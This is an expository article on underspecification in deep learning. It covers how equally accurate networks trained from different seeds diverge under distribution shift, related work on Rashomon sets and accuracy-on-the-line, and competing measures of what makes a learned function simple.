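# Underspecification in deep learning: whether neural networks favour simple solutions, and how data representation affects the answer

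## What is an underspecified learning problem?

In supervised learning, a computer program learns to predict an output from an input by fitting examples that include the right answer. The inputs might be photographs of skin, and the outputs, or labels, "benign" and "malignant". Training produces a predictor, a function that returns an output for any input of the right format, including unlabelled ones. A learning problem is underspecified when a training procedure could return many predictors that score about equally well on unseen data of the same kind, so that something other than the data determines which one it returns.

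### How people train and test a predictor

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the usual workflow. The practitioner first splits the labelled examples at random into a training set and a held-out set, then chooses a function class, the set of all predictors that the procedure could return. With a neural network, this means choosing an architecture, which is a fixed layout of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers (parameters), often millions or billions of them. Each setting of the parameters gives one predictor in the class.

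A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. For a numerical label $y$ and a prediction $f(x)$, a simple choice is the squared error, $(f(x)-y)^2$. The average loss over a whole distribution of inputs is the predictor's risk. Nobody has the whole distribution, so training minimises the average loss over the training examples. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from random parameter values and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. Most practitioners use the stochastic version, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

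The practitioner then tests the predictor on the held-out examples. Because the split was random, these examples follow the same distribution as the training data, so a good score is sound evidence that the predictor will do well on more inputs from that distribution. It is much weaker evidence about inputs from a different distribution. A difference between the training data and the data a model handles later is called a distribution shift. Such shifts are common, and can happen when a clinic buys a new camera or starts to see patients from another region.

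Most research on this subject uses four architectures. The simplest, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), arranges units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small filters across the picture, applying the same weights at every location. Pooling layers shrink the result by replacing each small patch of values with its maximum or average.

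A residual network has shortcuts that add the input $x$ of a block of layers to the layers' output $F(x)$, so the layers have to learn only the correction $F$. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained residual networks of up to 152 layers on a large image collection. The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, works on sequences such as the words of a sentence. At each position, it uses attention to compute a weighted sum of information from the other positions, with weights that depend on the content, and then applies a small fully connected network to the result.

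### Many predictors with the same score

The standard definition of underspecification comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their term for the full procedure of training and validating a predictor is a pipeline. Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the function class and $R(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ on the training distribution. Now collect every predictor whose risk is nearly the lowest that the class allows:

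$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The pipeline is underspecified when it could return many distinct members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. A system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations is underspecified in the same way. For example, $u + v = 10$ has infinitely many solutions, so choosing one requires a rule that the equation doesn't contain.

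In a training pipeline, that extra rule can be quite arbitrary. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, give as examples the random seed that sets the starting parameters, the order of the data and even the hardware. They describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. A good predictor may well be in $\mathcal{F}^*$, but nothing in the pipeline guarantees that training will return it.

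However, two different networks can make the same predictions. *Underspecification in deep learning* (Phuong, 2021) distinguishes two levels of freedom: many functions fit a given dataset, and many parameter settings express a given function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the parameters but leaves every output the same. This second kind of freedom is harmless here because only differences between functions can matter to a user.

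Underspecification is closely related to what statisticians have long called the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data equally well. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits the term to Leo Breiman in 2001. Teney and colleagues regard the two ideas as almost synonymous, except that the Rashomon effect concerns only fit to the original distribution. They measure the degree of underspecification as the share of the function class, by volume, occupied by predictors that have low training and validation risk but disagree with one another on nearly all shifted inputs. Taken literally, the last condition is too strict, since three yes-or-no classifiers can't all disagree with each other about the same input, but the definition is right to emphasize disagreement on shifted inputs. Researchers in medical imaging use the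 word in the same spirit. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), it covers models with similar validation accuracy that differ substantially out of distribution.

### A worked example with two inputs

The smallest interesting case has two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $y$ that is either 1 or −1. In the training data both inputs always equal the label. To give the numbers a meaning, borrow an illustration from Teney and colleagues, in which photographs show birds in nature and cars in cities. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the object has the shape of a bird and −1 if it has the shape of a car, and let $x_2$ be 1 for a natural background and −1 for a street. Consider the predictors

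$$f(x_1, x_2) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

On any training example, $x_1 = x_2 = y$, so the output is $ay + (1-a)y = y$, which is correct for every value of $a$. Held-out examples come from the same distribution, so every value of $a$ is also correct on them, however large the test set.

For a photograph of a bird on a street, the input is $(1, -1)$ and the output is $a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$. With $a = 1$, the predictor uses only shape and outputs 1, "bird". With $a = 0$, it uses only background and outputs −1, "car". Values of $a$ between 0 and 1 give every output in between. All these predictors belong to $\mathcal{F}^*$, but they disagree about a photograph that most people would find easy to classify.

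Suppose we train the predictor $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ by gradient descent on squared error. Since $x_1 = x_2$ on every training example, each step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings the sum $w_1 + w_2$ to 1 but leaves the difference $w_1 - w_2$ at its initial value. The output for the bird in the street, at $(1, -1)$, is $w_1 - w_2$, so the random initialisation determines it and further training on the same data will not change it.

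A single example can fix this. If we add the input $(1, -1)$ with the label 1 to the training set, only $a = 1$ still fits. In real problems, the difficulty is knowing which example to add.

### When the best predictor is itself at fault

A predictor can also fail under a distribution shift for a reason unrelated to ties. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. In one of their examples, doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, so the ink is a clue to malignancy in a collection of clinical photographs. If the ink adds information that the lesion's appearance doesn't supply, the predictor with the lowest risk on the training distribution has to use it. That predictor will misjudge photographs from a setting where the ink no longer means the same thing. The error is in the objective the practitioner chose, not in how well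 training met it.

To see the difference, suppose that in the two-input example $x_2$ still always equals the label, but $x_1$ equals it only 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The mean squared error of $f$ is now $0.4a^2$, which has a single minimum at $a = 0$, so the problem is no longer underspecified. If $x_2$ is the background, the best predictor on this distribution classifies every bird on a street as a car, whatever the random seed.

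Structural failure calls for different data or a different objective, because the predictor that scores best under the current one is bad. Under underspecification, an acceptable predictor already scores as well as any other, so the remedy is to make training favour it. The distinction is not always sharp. Suppose that the shape feature $x_1$ agrees with the label 99.9% of the time. The background is still the better feature, but a predictor that uses shape alone makes only about one error in a thousand. A test set of ordinary size may not reveal that difference, so for practical purposes the two predictors are tied again.

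### Why some inductive bias is unavoidable

No algorithm can avoid arbitrary choices by relying on the data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. Someone has tried six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four ways to label those two, all consistent with the six already tried. Any prediction is right about both bowls in one of the four cases, about one bowl in two cases, and about neither in the last, so on average every algorithm is right about one of the two bowls.

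According to the no-free-lunch theorem, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside the training set, averaged over all possible targets with equal weight. A target is a true assignment of labels to inputs. With two classes, the expected error is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Wolpert (1996) concluded in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that cross-validation, which selects the algorithm that does best on held-back data, is no better on this average than selecting the algorithm that does worst on that data.

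The no-free-lunch theorem's conclusion depends on weighting all targets equally, which amounts to assuming that the labels already seen carry no information about the others. Learning is impossible by construction under that assumption, so the theorem gives no reason to think that all algorithms are equally good in the actual world, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly object. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) support this objection with evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets to far fewer bits than random labels would need, which makes it extremely unlikely that those labels were drawn uniformly at random.

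A weaker claim holds without any averaging, namely that every algorithm whose only input is data does badly on some target where another algorithm does well. So an algorithm that beats guessing on at least one target must favour some targets at the expense of others. This preference is its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer some predictors over others that fit the data equally well. Tom Mitchell gave essentially this definition in 1980, according to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025). In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert links an algorithm's performance to how well its bias matches the targets that actually occur.

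*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this preference with an example. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the problem is to predict where it sends 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. Nearly everyone will guess $f(x) = x$ and answer 0. But the remainder when $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ is divided by 19 fits just as well and gives 9. Past experience alone cannot justify the guess either, because the same counting applies to a sequence of learning problems, where the earlier ones leave every possibility open for the next.

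A hard bias excludes some functions altogether. For example, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a convolutional network as an MLP with some parameters removed and others forced to share values. A soft bias keeps all the functions in the class but favours some of them, as a penalty on the high powers of a polynomial does. Underspecification is mostly a matter of soft bias, because $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains only functions that the architecture can represent.

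Held-out testing cannot replace a bias when the distribution shifts. It can show that a predictor works on further inputs from the training distribution, but that distribution never produces a bird on a street, so the choice between 1 and −1 there remains open. A trained network will still output something, and perhaps, as many researchers have conjectured, it follows the simplest rule that fits. Yet even in the two-input example, the output depends on how the inputs are scaled. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, the output for the bird on the street is 0. If the background is recorded on a scale ten times larger, which neither adds nor removes information, the output for the same photograph is close to −1.

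In *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) asked which of the solutions that fit the training data a deep network learns, and whether this depends on how the data are represented.

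## How differently do equally accurate networks behave?

Equally accurate networks often behave differently in use, so it matters which one training produces. Two networks that differ only in their random seed can agree on most held-out examples and still give very different answers when the inputs change, though how much they differ depends heavily on the kind of change.

### Retraining with a different seed

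D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training the same pipeline many times, changing only something that ought not to matter, usually the random seed. They checked that the predictors had nearly the same held-out performance and ran them all through stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary held-out testing doesn't cover. They then compared the spread of scores on the stress tests with the spread on held-out data.

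Some stress tests score a model separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a shifted distribution, such as photographs from a new camera, or alter individual inputs in ways that shouldn't change the answer.

The spread in stress-test scores matters more here than the average drop. If every copy gets worse by the same amount, the fault may lie in the data or the objective, but if some copies hold up and others fail, the training data didn't determine which behaviour the network would learn. The researchers also checked whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, because if they did, the copies weren't really equally accurate. The test is conservative because changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of near-optimal predictors, so a narrow spread is weak evidence that a problem is well specified.

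For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger residual network already trained on another image collection, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it on ImageNet, which means they continued training each copy on the new task. One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies artificial corruptions to the ImageNet test images, here at full strength. Another, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

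| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy among ResNet-50 copies is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on clean ones. Random variation in the choice of test images is too small to explain this, since it would contribute only about 0.2 points with 50,000 images. Held-out accuracy was not a useful predictor of which copies would handle the corruptions well. The copies differ little when brightness changes, and they also differ little on ObjectNet if we compare only their accuracy.

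The evidence from medical imaging is mixed. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, with a p-value of 0.007 in a statistical test that allowed for the smaller number of images from the new camera (287 against 3,712). Two copies gave about equally reliable predicted probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

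The result for skin conditions is much weaker. Ten copies of a classifier varied more within some skin types than overall, but small groups give noisier scores. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels and recomputed the spread. Of four skin types, only one stood out, with a p-value of 0.03. They didn't correct for having run four tests, as Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by four, raises it to 0.12.

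The language experiments used BERT, a transformer that learns from large amounts of text by filling in missing words. The researchers pre-trained five copies from different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 predictors correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared how similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each profession loosely in some copies (a correlation of 0.3) and closely in others (0.7). Held-out performance barely predicted how strong this correlation was (a rank correlation of 0.21), so a model evidently doesn't need strong gender associations to do this task well.

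The last case is a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospitals run routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing and number of tests predict injury whatever the results show. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs. The versions' held-out scores ranged from 34.6 to 36.6 on a measure that rewards finding true cases with few false alarms. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and deleted tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, scores fell and varied more between versions. These changes also altered the decisions of two versions that differed only in their seed, but mostly for different patients and times. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without time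 stamps did just as well on held-out data.

### Language models from BERT to 2026

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Held-out accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of examples.

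They then tested the models on sentence pairs whose similar wording is misleading. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, which swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. But the models were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in the test set. This consistency is relevant to whether networks favour simple solutions, because when different seeds lead to the same behaviour on shifted inputs, the cause is probably an inductive bias.

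McCoy and colleagues suggested that training could end at many different parameter settings that fit the data equally well, and later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that used syntax and the models that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the parameters. When D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with several pre-training seeds, held-out accuracy was again almost uncorrelated with performance on the misleading pairs (a rank correlation of 0.07). Its correlation with performance on sentences with spelling errors was higher, at about 0.4.

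Some of the variation in test accuracy between runs is luck, because a finite test set happens to suit some models better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from real differences in accuracy, using 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for accuracy on the whole distribution was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. Variation also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.8 across five seeds on one reasoning task, which is a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. It finds no support for the popular belief that the seed 42 is better than others.

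Pre-training from scratch is more stable, at least in average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the loss had spiked during training.

The models still often chose different answers to individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On a question with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer about 63% of the time.

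Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models agreed most about frequent words and function words such as "the". During training, they first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. This gives some reason to expect less variation between larger models on ordinary text, though not under a distribution shift.

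Networks with nearly the same loss can still behave differently. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only 0.008 between runs. Yet combining the predictions of several runs improved the loss, which couldn't happen if they all made the same predictions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites evidence that language models can keep recognisable traces of their training seed.

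*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of the same pipeline whose average scores on a set of tasks differed by 0.5 points, while their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6. The estimated effect of the new training method on grammar was −0.3 with one seed and +0.9 with another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, the only variance that the usual error bars cover.

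It is still unclear how much the seed matters for the largest current models. Few organisations can afford to train such a model ten times, and most of these studies used standard benchmarks rather than tests built to expose shortcuts.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians had described much of this before deep learning became common. The Rashomon effect takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set makes the effect precise. It contains every model in a class whose loss is below a chosen threshold $\tau$:

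$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \tau \,\}$$

Some researchers define the Rashomon set using the loss on the training data, and others use the risk on the whole distribution. The set of near-optimal predictors $\mathcal{F}^*$ is the Rashomon set whose threshold is just above the lowest achievable risk.

Predictive multiplicity means that models that fit the data about equally well make conflicting predictions. Teney and colleagues note that the term, like the Rashomon effect, concerns only the original distribution. McCoy's models, for instance, conflict on about 7% of ordinary examples, even though their accuracies differ by at most 1.2 points.

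Held-out accuracy limits predictive multiplicity. Whenever two classifiers disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. Two models with 1% error can disagree on at most 2% of inputs. For the ResNet-50 copies, with an error of about 24%, the limit is 48%, and pairs actually disagreed on 16% of ImageNet test images. A limit calculated from held-out error doesn't apply to a shifted distribution, where the error rates may be far higher. On ObjectNet, the same pairs disagreed on 51% of images. Part of that increase occurs because the images are harder, since two models that are each wrong three times out of four can often disagree by choosing different wrong labels.

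Linear models can have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic data. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so each predictor used a different variant from each group of near-duplicates. The predictors all did about equally well on British participants in a health study, but their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was only 0.135.

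### Training models that have to differ

Changing the seed finds alternative predictors only by chance, and it can miss whole families of them. Teney and colleagues instead train several models together and penalise them for being alike. The penalty uses the input gradient $\nabla_x f$, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. For each pair of models and each training example, it is

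$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_i(x),\, \nabla_x f_j(x)\big),$$

which is 0 when the two gradients are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. In the example with birds and cars, the predictor that uses only shape has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and the one that uses only background has $(0, 1)$. The penalty for this pair is 0, so both can fit the labels perfectly and satisfy the constraint.

Because real images have thousands of pixel values, models can make their gradients perpendicular by relying on different stray pixels and still make the same predictions on every natural photograph. The method therefore adds a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to directions in which real images vary. It estimates these directions from unlabelled images, ideally including the kind the model will be used on.

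The first experiment used collages of four small pictures, such as a digit in one corner and an item of clothing in another. In training, any one of the pictures was enough to predict the label, but in each of four test sets, only one picture, different each time, was still predictive. An ordinary network scored 99.8% when that picture was a handwritten digit from MNIST and about 50%, no better than guessing, on the other three test sets. The researchers then trained eight models with both penalties and fine-tuned them. The best model on each test set scored between 67% and 99.7%, close to models trained directly on the test conditions. Networks could therefore learn to use the other pictures, although ordinary training had led them to rely on the digit.

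The researchers propose using the number of models that can meet the constraints as a sign of how underspecified a problem is, but leave a thorough check to later work. The count is a rough measure because it can miss real disagreement. For example, a predictor that weights shape and background 70:30 and one that weights them 30:70 disagree about a bird on a street, but their gradients are far from perpendicular. The count also can't exceed the number of independent directions in which the data vary, which the researchers put at about 24 for the collages.

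A more realistic experiment tested tumour detection on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The researchers kept most of a trained network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. Ordinary retraining gave 68.4% accuracy on images from a new hospital. When they trained 12 classifiers with both penalties, the best reached 81.6%, and further fine-tuning and merging of models raised this to 82.5%.

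However, those figures assume that somebody picks the best model, and the method provides no way to do this. All the candidates fit the training data and do well on held-out data, because the method selects for both. Accuracy at the training hospitals didn't predict accuracy at new ones, and the best model for one new group of hospitals was typically not the best for another. There is also no general rule about which feature to trust, since shape may be right for birds while colour is a sensible choice for traffic signs. Averaging all the models doesn't avoid the choice, and simple averaging failed on the collages. Choosing a model therefore requires outside information, such as an expert's inspection of the models or labelled examples of the new conditions. A small number of examples may be enough. On Camelyon17, accuracy on fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospital had a correlation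 of 0.999 with accuracy on the rest.

### When held-out and shifted accuracy rise together

There is also serious evidence that models with equal held-out accuracy often have similar accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a later reproduction of it, the line explained 99.5% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.995$). For satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region, it explained 98.4%. Accuracy usually fell under the shift, but by a predictable amount. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of training data moved a model along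 the same line.

The lines are straight only after a transformation of both axes by $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A simple model shows how they can arise. Suppose the inputs in each of two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, scatter around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier whose weight vector $\theta$ has length 1 then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta \cdot \mu / \sigma)$. Let the shift scale the centre by $\alpha$, move it by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ and multiply the noise by $\gamma$. The new accuracy satisfies

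$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta \cdot \Delta.$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given weight vector, so the last term is small, of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. All classifiers then lie near a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

The argument fails when the shift isn't random relative to the models. A bird on a street changes the feature on which the equally accurate predictors differ. D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a theoretical model, a network with a random, fixed first layer, where they could choose a small shift that tripled one network's error while barely affecting another with the same held-out error.

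Miller and colleagues report exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relationship, with an $R^2$ of only 0.44. They see no clear contradiction with the work of D'Amour and colleagues, which seems right, because a line can fit models of widely different quality well even if models with equal held-out accuracy differ in shifted accuracy. If shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the transformed scale, an $R^2$ of 0.99 leaves a standard deviation of 0.05 around the line, or about two percentage points for models near 50% accuracy. So held-out accuracy can be an excellent guide when models differ widely in quality but still be a poor way to choose between models that are nearly tied.

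*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on data from a new source can move in opposite directions. The researchers retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks with different seeds and for different lengths of time. Within almost every network, the classifiers with slightly higher held-out accuracy did worse on images from the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were tiny under ordinary training, and the pattern became obvious only when the researchers added models trained to be diverse. But they also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets using standard training methods.

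They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how those studies chose their models. When they kept only models trained for the full length and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes became a vertical line. A study that keeps only the models with the best held-out accuracy can't find a trade-off.

An inverse relation between held-out and shifted accuracy is closer to structural failure, as with the surgical ink in skin photographs, and is not itself underspecification. Noisy labels can also produce it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with handwritten digits whose colour partly indicates the label. Held-out and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were. The same reversal appeared in a modified version of the satellite images on which Miller and colleagues had found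 one of their clearest linear trends, but not when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

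## What makes a learned function simple?

The claim that neural networks favour simple functions requires a definition of "simple". Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reviews seven definitions and finds no consensus among researchers. Some concern the shape of a function, such as how quickly its output changes as the input varies, while others concern how many bits it takes to describe the function. A function can be simple by one of these measures and as complex as possible by another.

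### Measures of shape

The most direct measure of a classifier's simplicity is the number of linear pieces in its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its answer changes. Shah and colleagues, whose definition Paren cites, measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of pieces needed to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. One piece is enough if the label changes once along an axis, but two are needed if it changes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. This number is hard to find outside toy datasets.

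Fourier analysis offers a measure that doesn't need a boundary. It writes a function as a sum of waves, and a function that varies slowly needs mostly low frequencies. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluate a network on a regular grid of inputs and average the frequencies $k$, weighting each by the size of its coefficient $\tilde f(k)$:

$$C_{\text{Fourier}}(f) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,|\tilde f(k)|}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\tilde f(k)|}$$

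They measure polynomial order the same way, but replace the waves with a fixed series of polynomials of increasing order. They prefer the Chebyshev polynomials, which begin $1$, $x$, $2x^2-1$. A straight line needs only the first two, so it gets a low score.

When the inputs are bits, the usual measure is sensitivity, the average number of single-bit flips that change the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) uses this measure, also known as total influence. If $x^{(i)}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped, then

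$$s(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \#\{\, i : f(x^{(i)}) \ne f(x) \,\}.$$

Functions of bits also have a Fourier expansion, which writes each function as a weighted sum of products of input bits, with inputs and outputs coded as 1 and −1. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) measures a function's complexity by its degree, which is the number of bits in the largest product with a nonzero weight. Sensitivity, a closely related measure, is the average number of bits per product, with each product counted in proportion to its squared weight.

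### Measures of description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $s$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a programming language $U$, with $|p|$ for the length of a program $p$ in bits,

$$K_U(s) = \min\{\, |p| : U(p) = s \,\}.$$

This also applies to functions. A function of seven bits with a one-bit output has $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so listing its outputs in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string called its truth table.

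A string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. According to the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, any two universal languages $U_1$ and $U_2$ have a constant $c$ such that $|K_{U_1}(s) - K_{U_2}(s)| < c$ for every string $s$. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) give the short proof in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*. Putting an interpreter for $U_2$, written in $U_1$, in front of the shortest $U_2$ program for $s$ gives a $U_1$ program for $s$. The interpreter adds the same length for every $s$. The same argument works in the other direction.

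The constant hardly matters for a long text. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, and concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* has a practically unique value. But a constant that large exceeds the entire 128-bit truth table of a small function. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that any particular string has minimal complexity on some machine, which we can build by adding a very short instruction that prints the string. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of two small functions is simpler. To compare them, we first have to choose a language and justify the choice on other grounds.

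Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can return it for every string. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues estimated it by brute force for very short strings in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012). They took about 26 trillion tiny computing machines, used symmetries to avoid running them all, and counted how often the machines produced each string. Strings that many machines produce have short programs. Even this calculation covered every string only up to 11 bits, and most strings of 12 to 16 bits.

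For longer strings, researchers usually substitute a compression method, most often Lempel-Ziv. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that hasn't occurred before, so a repetitive string gives few words. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) counts the words $N$ in both directions:

$$K_{LZ}(s) = \log_2(n)\,\frac{N(s) + N(s\ \text{reversed})}{2},$$

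where $n$ is the length of the string. A string of all zeros or all ones gets $\log_2(n)$. The method misses any regularity that doesn't show up as repetition. It rates the digits of π as highly complex, for example, although a short program prints them.

Real predictors make mistakes, and a two-part description length includes the cost of correcting them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write it as

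$$L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)} -\log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model $p$. The second is the number needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs and the model. With two equally likely labels, guessing takes one bit per label. A model that is right 90% of the time, and assigns its answers a probability of 0.9, needs about 0.47 bits per label, or 60 bits for 128 labels. A rule that is always right therefore gives a shorter total if its description is less than 60 bits longer than that model's.

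The model term is hard to measure for a neural network. Sending the weights means rounding them to some precision, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the choice of precision affects the result. They avoid this with a prequential code, in which the sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and training procedure. The sender encodes each block of labels using the network trained on the earlier blocks, so the receiver can repeat the training and never needs the weights. The number of extra bits this takes, compared with encoding all the labels using the final network, serves as the model term. In tests on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photograph collections, this quantity had a correlation of more than 0.9 with generalisation error.

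Another option is to base the code on the network's architecture. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives shorter descriptions to functions that fill more of the network's parameter space. This is a legitimate code, but with it, randomly chosen parameters tend to give simple functions by definition. Testing whether they favour simple functions requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't refer to the network.

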